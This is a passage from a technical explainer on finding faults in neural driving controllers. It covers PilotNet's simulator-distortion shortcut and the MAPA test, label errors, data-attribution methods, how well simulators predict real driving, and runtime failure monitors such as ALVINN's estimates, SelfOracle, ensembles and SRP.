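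The two models' repairs also differed in what they tested. GPT-6 Astra changed 144 weights and kept much of what the network had learned about the path ahead. Claude set 227 of the 253 weights to zero and wrote a new controller using the remaining 26. The new controller worked, but because Claude replaced almost everything, its success can't show which part of the old network was at fault.

On 12 November 2026, Oksanen tried the new weights on the real tractor, along a 2,779-metre path on a sloping field. Both repaired networks drove their sections without a takeover. Claude's repair was off the path by 19.8 centimetres on average (root mean square), close to the 18.5 centimetres of a standard hand-written method. Oksanen didn't test the unrepaired network on the tractor, so the results show that the new weights work there but not how much they improved the steering.

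## How are faults in the training data and the simulator found?

Oksanen's repairs worked in simulation and then on a real tractor. In 2019, however, NVIDIA's PilotNet networks scored better and better in a simulator while the car's driving on the road became less stable (Bojarski et al., 2020).

The team tested each network in a successor to the DAVE-2 simulator. Like the original, it warped recorded video to show the view from the simulated car. The main score was the mean distance between failures, where a failure meant a wheel touched the edge of the lane. Earlier scores had agreed with performance on the road, so the team assumed a better score meant better driving. In mid-2019 the team added training data, adjusted the network's layout and changed how it sampled the data. The simulator scores kept rising, but driving on the road got worse.

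Some recordings in which the human driver changed lanes were included in the simulator's tests by mistake. The networks had learned only to stay in their lane, yet they changed lanes perfectly. Nothing about the road called for a lane change, so the networks must have been getting the human's path from something else in the images.

### Where the distortions came from

The networks were using distortions that the warping software had added. The software treated the world as flat, so it left everything above the horizon in place and shifted everything below it sideways, by an amount that grew with the distance below the horizon. This shift is correct for a flat road but distorts anything that stands upright.

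If the simulated car is 1 metre to the right of the human driver's recorded path and a utility pole stands 20 metres ahead, the whole pole should appear about 2.9 degrees further left than in the recorded image. The software moves the base of the pole by that amount but leaves the part at the horizon where it was, so the pole leans. At PilotNet's original resolution of 3.9 pixels per degree, the base is about 11 pixels out of line with the part at the horizon. The lean is half as large if the car is half a metre off the path, and there is none if the car is on it. The direction and size of the lean therefore indicate which way the recorded path lies and how far away it is.

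The team had used the same software to make shifted training images, much as Pomerleau did for ALVINN, and had labelled each one with the path the human drove. A network could therefore match the labels by steering to remove the distortion. Such a network scores well in the simulator because it follows the human driver, who nearly always stayed in the lane, but on the road there are no distortions for it to steer by.

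ALVINN's training images had a similar fault, smeared lane lines, but Pomerleau's test images didn't. PilotNet's simulator warped its test images the same way as the training images, so the fault raised the score.

The engineers unknowingly made the problem worse by keeping changes that raised the simulator's score, which selected networks that relied more on the distortions. More accurate geometry might not have solved the problem, because the team found that networks could exploit the warping even in synthetic images of a flat world, apparently through pixel-level effects too subtle for people to see.

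### Driving the same road twice

To detect the fault, the team recorded the same stretch of New Jersey's Garden State Parkway twice, with a human driving near the left edge of the lane once and near the right edge once. The team then ran each network in the simulator on both recordings. A network that steers by the road should take the same position in the lane both times, while one that steers by the distortions should drift towards whichever side the human chose. This is an intervention like those in the previous section, because it changes the human's path but not the road.

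The team called the fault model affinity to perturbation artifacts, or MAPA, and measured it with this formula:

MAPA score = ½ × |(y_L − y_avg)/y_HL + (y_R − y_avg)/y_HR| × 100%.

Here y_L and y_R are the network's average distances from the lane centre, in metres, on the left and right recordings, and y_avg is the average of the two. The human's average distances are y_HL and y_HR. Distances are positive to the left and negative to the right.

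In the team's example, the human drives 1 metre left of centre and then 1 metre right, and the network drives half a metre to the same side each time. The average y_avg is 0, so the score is

½ × |0.5/1 + (−0.5)/(−1)| × 100% = 50%.

Subtracting y_avg removes any steady pull to one side. If the network drove 0.8 metres left on the left recording and 0.2 metres right on the other, y_avg would be 0.3 and the score would still be 50 per cent. If it drove 0.3 metres left both times, the score would be 0, so a score of 0 doesn't mean that a network drives well.

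The team intended a perfect copy of the human's driving to score 100 per cent, but the formula gives that score only when the human's two distances are equal. If the human drove 1 metre left and then half a metre right, a perfect copy would score 112.5 per cent. This flaw hardly matters for a test that has to separate very high scores from very low ones.

### Why new labels removed the fault

Networks trained to follow the human driver's path and tuned for a high simulator score often had MAPA scores above 50 per cent. The team replaced the driver's path with the centre of the lane, which people marked by hand in the recordings. MAPA scores fell below 5 per cent, and the new networks drove very well on the road.

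Bojarski and colleagues explain that human drivers wander around the lane centre, typically with a standard deviation of 20 centimetres, and that this wandering randomised the distortions relative to the new labels. Suppose the driver was 20 centimetres left of centre and the software shifted the view 50 centimetres to the right, which puts the car 30 centimetres right of centre. Under the old label, the correct path was 50 centimetres to the left, which matched the distortion exactly, while the lane lines showed only that the centre was 30 centimetres away. Under the new label, the correct answer was 30 centimetres, so the lane lines were exact and the distortion was off by 20 centimetres. Training with the new labels therefore rewarded the network for using the road instead of the distortions.

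The team also recorded with several cameras, usually three, mounted at different positions across the car, and picked one at random for each training example. The same lane position could then appear with different distortions. The account gives no on-road driving figures from just before and after the label change, so the evidence for the repair is mainly the fall in MAPA scores.

### The same shortcut in a newer system

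Simulators with less crude geometry than PilotNet's can have the same fault. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulator at the company comma.ai that estimates the distance to every pixel before it moves the viewpoint, so it doesn't need to assume a flat world. It still makes errors where those estimates are wrong, where an object hid part of the scene, and where light falls differently at night. These errors vary with how far the simulated car is from the recorded path, and the driving network learned to exploit them.

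Goff and colleagues limited how much information could reach the part of the network that steers. The first part of the network turns each image into numbers called features, and the second part uses the features from the last two seconds to steer. During training, they added random noise to the features so that together they could carry only about 700 bits. A feature can carry at most ½ log₂(1 + S) bits, where S is the strength of the signal relative to the noise. If S is 3, each feature can carry at most 1 bit. The first part has to learn to predict lane lines, road edges and the car ahead, which leaves little capacity for traces of the warping.

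Pomerleau's random noise failed because he added it to the pixels, where it hid thin lane lines. Noise in the features avoids this problem because the network has already condensed the lines into a few numbers. However, Goff and colleagues don't compare networks trained with and without the limit, so its effect is unclear.

They also tested their networks in MetaDrive, a simulator that draws its own scenes instead of warping recorded images. A network that steered by traces of the warping would probably have failed there.

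| How the network was trained | Returned to a good lane position | Completed a lane change | Error on recorded driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| On recorded driving only | 5 of 24 | 8 of 20 | 0.361 |
| By driving in warped recordings | 24 of 24 | 20 of 20 | 0.369 |
| By driving in a learned world model | 24 of 24 | 19 of 20 | 0.394 |

The network that drove worst had the lowest error on recorded data. The other two went into openpilot, comma.ai's driver-assistance system. Over about two months, 500 users had openpilot switched on for 48 per cent of the distance they drove when it ran the network trained on warped recordings, and for 52 per cent when it ran the one trained in a world model. These figures show that people found both networks useful, but not how often either made a mistake.

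### Wrong labels and hidden bugs

PilotNet's engineers also found faults in their labels. At one point, the predicted path jiggled from frame to frame, but the car still drove reasonably well because it responded too slowly to follow such rapid changes. The team eventually traced the jitter to wrongly labelled training data, and the path became steadier after they removed the bad labels.

A small share of wrong labels can cause large errors in the predicted path if they are concentrated in one kind of scene. A network trained to reduce squared error predicts roughly the average label for similar images. If one label in 50 is a metre too far to the right, the predicted path shifts by 2 centimetres when these errors are spread evenly, but by 50 centimetres at exit ramps when they make up half of the labels there.

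To find bad labels, the team ran a trained PilotNet on newly labelled recordings and picked out places where its path differed greatly from the label. Experienced labellers then checked these places. This check matters because a large disagreement can also mean that the label is right and the scene is hard. The method can still miss errors that the network learned from earlier labels.

Sometimes the labels were right but the data lacked examples the network needed. Before they had a suitable car, the engineers tested a network on a small wheeled robot, which followed a path for a few tens of metres and then drifted off. They suspected that the training images taught the network to recover from a sideways shift but not from pointing in the wrong direction. After they added rotated images, the robot stayed on a bicycle path.

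Just before a trade show in Las Vegas in January 2017, engineers trained PilotNet on the demonstration course during a rainy spell. Its driving got worse when the sun came out. Then the fencing and banners around the course changed, and the car failed to stay in its lane. PilotNet had probably learned to steer partly by these objects, as ALVINN had by the grass. The engineers retrained it on site with images of the new surroundings, and it drove well throughout the show. This retraining was enough for a demonstration on one course, but it wouldn't prepare the car for later changes in the surroundings.

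A network can still produce a usable path despite such faults, so the team looked for hidden bugs by plotting performance against the amount of training data. More data should improve performance, but the curve often flattened. A flat curve can mean that the network is too small, which engineers can check by enlarging it, but the cause was often corrupt training data. After the team fixed a bug, performance improved again until the curve flattened at a higher level.

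A learning curve can reveal a fault only if the fault affects the score it plots. In 2019 the simulator's scores were still rising, so a curve based on them would not have revealed the MAPA fault.

The team also recommended checking each piece of software by an independent method. To test the warping software, they photographed a scene from two known camera positions, transformed one picture to match the other, and subtracted one from the other. If the software worked, the difference image was close to zero everywhere. This test can reveal a large error in the geometry, but a near-zero difference doesn't rule out MAPA, since networks could apparently use traces that people couldn't see.

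### Tracing a behaviour to training examples

PilotNet's engineers found bad labels by looking for disagreements. Data attribution methods start from a behaviour and estimate which training examples contributed to it. The most direct way to measure an example's effect is to remove it, retrain the network and compare the results, but doing that for each of a million images would take too much computation.

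An influence function estimates the effect without retraining. It calculates how the network would change if one example counted slightly more in training:

influence = −∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ.

The last term, ∇ℓ, is the gradient of the example's error and represents the example's pull on the weights. H measures how sharply the total training error curves as the weights change. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, converts the pull into a movement of the weights, because the same pull moves them further where the error curves less. ∇f measures how f, a measure of performance, responds to that movement.

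Suppose a network has one weight, ∇ℓ is 0.4, H is 2 and ∇f is 3. The influence is −3 × 0.4/2 = −0.6. If the training set has 100 examples, removing this one should raise performance by about 0.6/100 = 0.006. Real networks have far too many weights to calculate H exactly, so researchers use approximations.

Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, adapted the method to robots, for which the important outcome is success at a whole task. Their procedure has four steps:

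1. Let the trained robot attempt the task, for example 25 times, and score each attempt +1 for success or −1 for failure.
2. For every action the robot took, estimate how much each human demonstration made that action more likely.
3. Add up these estimates for each demonstration, counting them as positive in successful attempts and negative in failed ones.
4. Remove the demonstrations with the lowest totals and retrain.

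One experiment studied a fault much like ALVINN's reliance on grass. A robot arm had to take a book from a shelf, pulling it out horizontally if nothing lay on top and vertically if another book did. The training set had equal numbers of both movements, but most of the horizontal pulls were against a white background. In tests with a white background, the robot often pulled horizontally even when another book was on top, and that book fell. The robot succeeded in 44 per cent of its attempts.

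CUPID gave low scores to demonstrations of horizontal pulls against a white background. After the researchers removed these demonstrations and retrained the robot, it succeeded in 84 per cent of attempts. A competing method, which looked for differences between failed and successful attempts, apparently identified the stacked book as the cause of the failures. The book was present in the failures, but the background caused the wrong movement.

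The improvement, from 11 successes in 25 attempts to 21 in 25, is probably too large to be chance. But Agia and colleagues had built the fault into the data, so they knew what the low-scoring demonstrations had in common. In an ordinary investigation, an engineer would still have to work out what is wrong with the examples at the bottom of the method's ranking.

The estimates also ignore interactions between examples, so two near-identical bad demonstrations might each look harmless because removing one leaves the other in place. The estimates are noisy when the robot makes few attempts, and calculating them for a full set of demonstrations takes about as much computation as training the robot. Attribution can't help much when the data contain nothing harmful. On one simulated task, for example, removing almost any demonstration made the robot worse.

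#### Attribution for driving networks

Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *PAD*, used influence functions to estimate the value of 208,413 synthetic demonstrations for three driving planners. To check the estimates, they ranked the demonstrations for one planner by value, divided them into five equal groups, and retrained the planner without each group in turn. When trained on all five groups, the planner scored 84.31 on an extended version of NAVSIM's metric. Removing either of the two lowest-valued groups raised the score, by 0.70 in one case and 1.41 in the other. Removing the highest-valued group lowered it by 1.30.

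The rank correlation between estimated value and the effect of removal was −0.90, where −1 would be perfect. Xu and colleagues give a p-value of 0.037, but the formula behind it is unreliable for five points. Of the 120 possible orders of five groups, five match the prediction at least this well and five match its reverse at least this well, so the exact two-sided p-value is 10/120, or 0.083. The result is encouraging but far from conclusive. Because each group contained about 40,000 demonstrations, it also doesn't show that the method can find a single bad demonstration.

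The method worked better for choosing training data. The same planner scored 88.3 when trained on real data and the highest-valued quarter of the synthetic demonstrations, compared with 85.7 for a random quarter and 84.8 for real data alone.

The values hardly agreed between planners, with correlations of 0.026 to 0.107. For any two planners, the highest-valued quarters shared 14.6 to 15.5 per cent of their combined demonstrations, compared with about 14.3 per cent for two random quarters. Xu and colleagues conclude that a demonstration's value depends on the planner that learns from it. Noise in the estimates could also produce such low agreement. Comparing the values from two training runs of the same planner would help distinguish these explanations.

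PAD is also less suited to diagnosis than CUPID. When CUPID counts a failed attempt as negative, it penalises demonstrations that encouraged the robot's own bad actions. PAD instead estimates how much a demonstration would help the planner match the reference path in each test scene, and gives a negative weight to scenes where the planner scored below average. A demonstration can therefore lose value because it would help the planner follow the reference path in a scene it handles badly, even though an engineer trying to repair that scene would want to keep the demonstration.

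Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only synthetic demonstrations within NAVSIM and that their estimates ignore interactions. *TUCO* (2026) uses influence functions for a related problem, choosing which simulated demonstrations to combine with real ones when training a robot.

### How well do simulators predict road driving?

Results from PilotNet's simulator sometimes matched those on real roads. When the team gave the network a more detailed view of the distant road, the simulated distance between failures rose by 50 per cent, and the network stopped swerving at exits both in simulation and on real roads.

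Many newer simulators use neural reconstruction, in which software learns a 3D model of a scene from recorded images and can then draw it from other viewpoints. One common technique, Gaussian splatting, represents the scene as many small, soft-edged blobs of colour.

*Cam2Sim* (Jannussi, Lambertenghi and colleagues, 2026) tested a DAVE-2-type network on a real street and in two simulated versions of it. The network steered a Volkswagen along 450 metres of a residential road in Munich and completed all three real drives. In a version of the street drawn by CARLA's ordinary graphics, it failed all three times, after 20 to 23 per cent of the route. An engineer who relied on those simulated drives would have rejected a network that could handle the real street. With images from a Gaussian-splatting reconstruction, the network completed all three simulated drives.

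The reconstruction predicted the car's path less accurately. In 67.3 per cent of the recorded positions, the simulated car was outside the corridor that the real drives had followed, by an average of 49 centimetres. Its steering was also about a quarter less jittery than on the road. The simulator correctly predicted whether the network would finish, but testing in it could have missed a fault that made the car drive too close to parked vehicles. The test covers only one street at 20 kilometres per hour.

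*Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger comparison from NVIDIA, which matched real drives with neural reconstructions of the same scenes and used the same driving policy in both. It included 138 pairs at intersections and 75 on curved roads. The correlation between real and simulated results was above 0.9 for both the closest distance to another vehicle and the average distance from the lane centre. Some of this agreement may come from the scenes themselves, because a narrow, busy street brings other cars close in both reality and simulation.

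Luo and colleagues use pairs of real drives and their simulations to correct the simulated results. Suppose the closest distance averages 10 metres in the real drives, 12 metres in simulations of those same drives, and 11 metres in a much larger set of simulations. The lower average in the larger set suggests that the real drives happened to include easier scenes than usual. If simulated and real distances change one for one, the corrected estimate is 10 + (11 − 12) = 9 metres. At intersections, this method made 138 real drives as informative about the average as 807 without simulation.

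The benefit depends on how strongly simulated and real results are correlated. For a four-legged robot, the correlation was only 0.07 for errors in following speed commands, and the simulator added almost nothing until the researchers trained a small network to correct its output. Because the method estimates averages, it also can't show how often a car will do something rare and dangerous.

#### Better in simulation, but good enough on the road?

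A simulator can rank two networks correctly and still give a poor idea of how well either will drive. *Keep or Roll Back* (2026) tested two versions of a driving network called ReCogDrive on a full-sized vehicle. The developers had trained the newer version by reinforcement learning, with the NAVSIM score as its reward. It scored 0.904, compared with 0.861 for the older one. In all six pairs of drives around a 144-metre curve, the newer version went further before the safety driver took over. If the versions were equally good, the newer one would have a 1 in 64 chance of going further in all six. But the newer version averaged only 51.6 metres and the older one 41.2, and no drive got past the first half of the curve. Neither version had trained on data from that vehicle, which may explain much of the failure.

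*DREAM* (2026) found a similar pattern for robot arms. Its simulation of a reconstructed workspace ranked three kinds of controller correctly on two tasks, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.99, but the simulated success rates were mostly 7 to 14 percentage points too low.

Evidence from a simulator's own developers needs particular care. *RealEngine* (2025) reports that NAVSIM scores differed by only about 1 per cent between paths planned from real sensor data and paths planned from its own simulated data. *DecoupleGS* (2026) tested four simulators with a different planner, whose average path error was 0.76 metres on real images. The error rose to 1.15 metres on RealEngine's images, the worst of the four, and to 0.82 metres on DecoupleGS's, the best. The planners and measures differ, so both results may be correct, but each simulator did best in its own developers' tests. Both tests used recorded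 data and were not closed-loop.

Agreement between two simulators is even weaker evidence. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) found that scores from the second version of NAVSIM accounted for about 80 per cent of the variation in closed-loop scores among 83 planners, but the closed-loop scores came from another simulator.

#### Old distortions in new simulators

Images from neural reconstructions get worse as the car moves away from the recorded path, the same property that misled PilotNet's engineers. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) lists blur, ghosting, missing regions and false shapes among the results, and warns that they may affect a network's behaviour. According to *Argus* (2026), the AlpaSim simulator keeps the car within 4 metres of the recorded path for this reason. *RECAST* (2026) points out that moving another vehicle off its recorded path can reveal sides that the camera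 never saw, and errors in drawing them can disturb the planner under test.

The two-recordings test doesn't depend on how a simulator makes its images, so engineers could use it on these simulators too. They could also test in a second simulator. In *Lao Siji*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a version of the openpilot network by letting it drive in AlpaSim. It scored 0.907 on their AlpaSim test, while WA-JEPA, a planner that hadn't trained there, scored 0.331. On HUGSIM, a different reconstruction simulator, the openpilot version scored 0.460 and WA-JEPA scored 0.461.

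AlpaSim's distortions may not be the reason, because the two simulators also use different scenes and scoring rules. Much of the benefit of training did carry over to HUGSIM, where the original openpilot network scored only 0.182. But an engineer who had only the AlpaSim scores would have greatly overestimated Lao Siji's advantage over WA-JEPA.

Gao and colleagues also found a fault in the part of AlpaSim that carries out a network's planned path. It controls the car to reach each planned position on time, with no penalty for sharp steering. When a plan required harder braking than the car could manage, the software steered sharply instead and spun the car. This happened in 32 of 433 scenes when they passed the network's plan directly to the simulator. They fixed the problem without retraining the network by adding software that adjusts the plan's timing to keep braking within limits.

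## Can a controller signal that it is about to fail?

Checking the training data and the simulator doesn't remove every fault. A monitor that runs during the drive could slow the car, hand control to a human or mark the moment for engineers to examine. Pomerleau developed two such monitors for ALVINN. He had trained separate networks for different kinds of road, and the system had to identify which of them, if any, was reliable at a given moment.

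### A misshapen output as a warning

ALVINN's 30 output units should form one smooth hill of activity with its peak at the chosen steering direction. Pomerleau's output-appearance estimate treats a misshapen hill as a sign of trouble. Software finds the ideal hill closest to the actual output and adds up the squared differences between them:

E = Σ (aⱼ − tⱼ)²

Here aⱼ is output unit j's total input, before the tanh function, and tⱼ is the total that would produce the ideal activity. Pomerleau compared totals because the earliest sign of trouble is usually a flattened peak, which barely changes the activities. If a unit near the peak reaches 0.95 when the ideal is 0.99, its total is 0.81 too low. A unit at 0.50 with an ideal of 0.54 has the same gap in activity, but its total is only 0.05 too low. Comparing totals instead of activities raised the correlation between E and the network's steering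 error by 0.1 to 0.2.

To measure that correlation, Pomerleau had a person drive while the network proposed steering directions that the van did not follow. The correlation averaged 0.82 over several trials on different kinds of road. At a fork, the network's output had two peaks, one for each road, and E rose sharply. The van could use this rise to recognise an intersection. If its map called for a right turn, it then steered by the right-hand peak. Using this method, the van drove a 400-metre course with three intersections.

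The estimate depends on how the output units represent steering. Pomerleau also tried a coding in which only the unit for the correct direction should be active, and the correlation fell to about 0.3. With that coding, a slight shift of the road has to switch one unit off and its neighbour on. Training therefore gives large weights to a few pixels, which can produce a clean peak by themselves. With the hill, each pixel has little influence, so a clean peak normally forms only when many pixels support the same direction.

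A network can also produce a clean peak for an unfamiliar scene. Pomerleau trained a network on artificial two-lane roads with unbroken lines, then showed it a road with a long gap in the right-hand line. The output was almost the same as for a normal road, and its peak was slightly closer to the ideal. The remaining lines all suggested driving straight ahead and nothing suggested another direction, so the output kept its shape. Driving straight ahead was reasonable, but the gap could have been the exit the van was supposed to take.

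A guardrail in place of the grass beside the highway would have been a harder test of Pomerleau's method, which assumes that when many pixels support one direction, that direction is usually correct. The grass covers many pixels that change together, so a guardrail there could produce a clean peak at the wrong direction. Pomerleau didn't report testing either of his two monitors on the guardrail images.

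### Redrawing the road from four hidden units

Pomerleau's other monitor measures how unfamiliar the image is. Four hidden units can't record every detail of 960 pixels, so they come to represent the features that were common in training. If software redraws the image from those four activities, the result should look much like the original only if the road is familiar.

Pomerleau first redrew the image by running the input weights backwards, which he called backdriving:

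rᵢ = tanh(Σ wᵢₕoₕ)

Here rᵢ is the redrawn value of pixel i, oₕ is the activity of hidden unit h, and wᵢₕ is the weight between them. The sum covers the four hidden units. The reconstruction error is 1 − ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the original and redrawn pixels. It is 0 for a perfect match and 1 for no correlation. Correlation is unaffected by overall brightness and contrast, which can differ between the two images even on a familiar road.

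On one stretch of road, reconstruction error correlated with steering error at 0.76, compared with 0.87 for the output-appearance estimate. Some of the difference came from unnecessary warnings. For example, reconstruction error rose at a left turn sharper than most in the training images, although the network steered correctly.

Backdriving also has trouble with roads that look different but need the same steering. Pomerleau trained a network on two artificial images. The road's position and angle differed between them, but the correct response to both was to drive straight ahead. Steering correctly did not require distinguishing the images, so the network's hidden units responded identically to both. Running the weights backwards from that one pattern of activity produces both roads on top of each other, so even an image from the training set looks unfamiliar.

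Pomerleau solved this by adding 960 output units, one for each pixel, and training the network to reproduce its input, as an autoencoder does, as well as to steer. When he repeated the two-road experiment with this network, two of the hidden units represented the steering direction and the other two distinguished the roads. The second pair had almost no effect on the steering. The extra outputs almost doubled the number of weights, but he saw no loss of driving accuracy.

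In *Input Reconstruction Reliability Estimation*, Pomerleau tested input reconstruction on a quarter-mile stretch that began as a single-lane path and became a two-lane street. The correlation between reconstruction error and steering error was 0.92. The output-appearance estimate did nearly as well for the same network, at 0.90. The van used the reconstruction errors of several networks to select the most reliable one, and drove on one-, two- and four-lane roads at up to 30 miles per hour.

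The 0.92 correlation is less impressive because the test included two kinds of road. The network had trained on single-lane roads, and both errors were much higher on the two-lane street. Suppose half the images came from each road and both errors averaged four within-road standard deviations higher on the street. Their correlation would be 0.8 even if the two errors were uncorrelated within each road. The test shows that the monitor can detect a kind of road the network had not trained on, which is what Pomerleau needed for choosing between networks. It is weaker evidence that the monitor can predict individual mistakes on a familiar road.

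### SelfOracle and the cost of false alarms

Stocco and Calzana (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, used reconstruction error to monitor larger steering networks, including a version of DAVE-2. Their system, SelfOracle, uses an autoencoder that is separate from the controller. The autoencoder learns to redraw images from normal driving, and its error is the average squared difference between the original and redrawn pixels. SelfOracle averages this error over several frames so that one odd image doesn't set off an alarm.

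SelfOracle sets its alarm threshold by fitting a gamma distribution, a lopsided curve for positive numbers, to the errors from normal driving. In one example the curve had a shape of 15 and a rate of 392, which gives an average error of 15/392 = 0.038. The threshold is then about 0.056 if engineers accept false alarms 5 per cent of the time, or about 0.065 if they accept them 1 per cent of the time.

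The test had 72 simulated drives with three steering networks on three tracks, in normal conditions and with rain, snow, fog or changing daylight. A failure was a crash or leaving the road. An alarm counted as a correct prediction only if it came in a period of about three seconds that ended more than four seconds before the failure. These are the results for the type of autoencoder that predicted the most failures at the 5 per cent setting:

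| Intended false-alarm rate | Failures predicted | False alarms in altered conditions | False alarms in normal conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 405 of 526 (77 per cent) | 11.9 per cent | 4.6 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 294 of 526 (56 per cent) | 5.2 per cent | 0.2 per cent |

In their introduction, Stocco and Calzana pair the detection rate of 77 per cent with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, but the two figures come from different settings. An hour contains 1,200 three-second periods, so a false-alarm rate of 4.6 per cent could mean about 55 false alarms an hour in normal driving. A rate of 0.2 per cent would mean two or three, but the system would miss nearly half of the failures.

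SelfOracle could predict failures up to six seconds ahead, and its performance hardly fell as the warning time increased. This is less useful than it sounds because the simulator changed the weather and light gradually over a minute, so conditions six seconds before a crash were nearly as bad as at the crash. An alarm that only detected heavy rain would also seem to predict crashes in heavy rain. Stocco and Calzana advise caution about this result for much the same reason. In the altered conditions, 1,027 of SelfOracle's 1,432 alarms at the 5 per cent setting were false, because the networks often drove safely through scenes that the autoencoder redrew badly.

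### Failures in familiar scenes

A faulty controller can fail on a sunny road that the autoencoder reconstructs well. In *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024) tested this with deliberately faulty versions of DAVE-2, measuring how many failures SelfOracle predicted one, two and three seconds ahead. On average, it predicted 95 per cent in extreme weather and 84 per cent in milder bad weather, but only 57 per cent when a faulty network drove in the sun, falling to 41 per cent at three seconds ahead.

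They compared SelfOracle with ensembles, which are groups of networks with the same design and training data but different random starting weights. The monitor raises an alarm when the networks in an ensemble disagree about how to steer. A five-network ensemble predicted 92 per cent of the faulty networks' failures and gave no false alarms in that part of the test. It took 2.5 milliseconds per image, compared with 12.8 for SelfOracle. In extreme weather, however, only 42 per cent of its alarms were correct, compared with 72 per cent of SelfOracle's.

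The ensembles' success doesn't show that a faulty network can detect its own fault. Grewal and colleagues built the ensembles from networks that drove reliably, and apparently ran them on images recorded while the faulty networks were driving. If so, the ensembles measured how much reliable networks disagreed about images from a badly driven car. An ensemble also misses any mistake that all its members share, as differential testing does.

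### Warnings from a driving policy's internal activity

A monitor can also learn directly from failures. Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *SRP*, trained one to read the internal activity of three driving policies, DriveTransformer, UniAD and VAD, without changing how they drove. SRP stands for Structured Representation Probe, and like the probes of other cars' future positions, it is linear. Inside these policies, separate lists of numbers represent each nearby road user, the car itself and each part of the road. SRP gives each list a risk score, a weighted sum of its numbers, with different weights for road users, the car and the road. It then combines the N scores:

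g = log((1/N) Σ exp(ℓₙ))

where ℓₙ is the risk score of list n. This keeps one dangerous object from disappearing in an average. Suppose one cyclist scores 5 and nine other objects score 0. The ordinary average is 0.5, but g is log((e⁵ + 9)/10) = 2.76. Dividing by N keeps a crowded road from raising the score just because it contains more objects. A final step converts g to a number between 0 and 1, and the monitor raises an alarm if this number passes a threshold.

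Liang and colleagues ran the policies on Bench2Drive's 220 simulated routes and recorded collisions, red-light and stop-sign violations, and departures from the route. SRP learned to give high scores to moments in the two seconds before a failure. They also trained it to predict the type of failure, which improved the general warning. They used 132 routes for training, 44 for choosing its settings and the other 44 for testing.

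They compared SRP with three monitors that use the policy's outputs, such as its plans and its predictions of other vehicles. Temporal consistency, which measures how much the policy's recent plans and commands have changed, was the strongest of the three overall. One measure of a monitor is the probability that it scores a random moment just before a failure higher than a random other moment. Guessing would give 0.5. For SRP, the probability was 0.833 on DriveTransformer, 0.868 on UniAD and 0.853 on VAD, compared with 0.715, 0.751 and 0.810 for temporal consistency.

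A monitor in a car also needs a threshold that engineers have fixed in advance. The main results in *SRP* use thresholds chosen on the test routes themselves, which would be impossible in real use. With thresholds from the 44 earlier routes, the results were more mixed:

| Policy | Monitor | False alarms | Failures predicted | Average warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveTransformer | Temporal consistency | 4.3 per cent | 60.1 per cent | 0.71 s |
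| DriveTransformer | SRP | 5.2 per cent | 43.7 per cent | 0.62 s |
| UniAD | Temporal consistency | 4.8 per cent | 55.7 per cent | 0.73 s |
| UniAD | SRP | 5.7 per cent | 76.5 per cent | 1.16 s |
| VAD | Temporal consistency | 4.4 per cent | 69.8 per cent | 1.07 s |
| VAD | SRP | 5.8 per cent | 81.2 per cent | 1.40 s |

SRP did better on two policies and worse on DriveTransformer, and it gave more false alarms on all three. The last two columns include at most one failure from each of the 44 test routes, so a few failures could noticeably change the percentages.

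The average warning time counts each missed failure as zero seconds. For the failures SRP did warn of, the average was 1.4 to 1.7 seconds. At 50 kilometres per hour, a car covers about 20 metres in 1.4 seconds and can stop within 12 metres with hard braking. The warning is therefore early enough for automatic braking but leaves a human little time to take over. A false-alarm rate of 5 per cent is also high for everyday use, because the alarm would be on for three minutes in every hour if that rate held in ordinary driving.

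### Are the internals necessary?

SRP's advantage may come partly from being trained on recorded failures, whereas temporal consistency originally used a fixed formula. When Liang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the temporal-consistency measurements, it gave an average warning of 0.69 seconds on DriveTransformer, almost the same as SRP's 0.70. (Both figures use thresholds chosen on the test routes.) On UniAD, SRP's average warning was still clearly longer, at 1.12 seconds against 0.81.

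Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, tested this more directly with VAD. They trained small networks of the same type on different inputs to predict when VAD's planned path would differ from the human driver's by more than two metres on average. A network given 512 numbers from VAD's internal activity scored 0.868 on the same kind of measure. One given 24 numbers describing the car's motion, the driving command and the planned path scored 0.924. A network given both sets scored 0.917, so adding the internal activity brought no measurable improvement.

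The planned path has an unfair advantage in this test because it is part of the definition of failure. Advani and colleagues therefore also tried to predict when the path would touch the road boundary. The 24 numbers contained no map, but they still scored 0.818, compared with 0.780 for the internal activity. For predicting a pass within a metre of another road user, the internal activity scored 0.705 and the 24 numbers scored 0.703.

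This doesn't refute SRP, because the tests used recorded driving and the planned paths never led to real collisions. But it shows that a probe's success at predicting failures doesn't prove that engineers need to look inside the policy. Much of SRP's predictive power also came from the car's own state. Without it, SRP predicted 31.0 per cent of DriveTransformer's failures, down from 49.7 per cent, again with thresholds chosen on the test routes.

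Advani and colleagues also found a problem like the one in ALVINN's test on two kinds of road. Their monitors for predicting when VAD would head in the wrong direction had mostly learned that turns are difficult, and could hardly predict which turns would go wrong. The monitors scored above 0.9 overall, but the driving command alone, such as an instruction to turn left, scored 0.795, because heading errors are common in turns and rare on straight roads. On sharp curves alone, every monitor was close to chance.

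### Harmless novelty and confident mistakes

Pomerleau expected his two monitors to make opposite errors. The output-appearance estimate can miss a problem when an unfamiliar scene still produces a clean peak. Reconstruction error can raise a false alarm over something that doesn't affect the steering. For example, a network trained with structured noise can steer well beside a truck, but the truck may cover several hundred of the 960 pixels and make the reconstructed image very different from the original.

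Unfamiliar inputs are therefore not a reliable sign that a controller will err. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that engineers should judge a monitor by how well it catches wrong outputs, since a monitor that is excellent at spotting unusual inputs can make a system look safer than it is. Advani and colleagues, for example, found that the unfamiliarity of VAD's front-camera features scored 0.500 at predicting bad plans or collisions, which is no better than chance.

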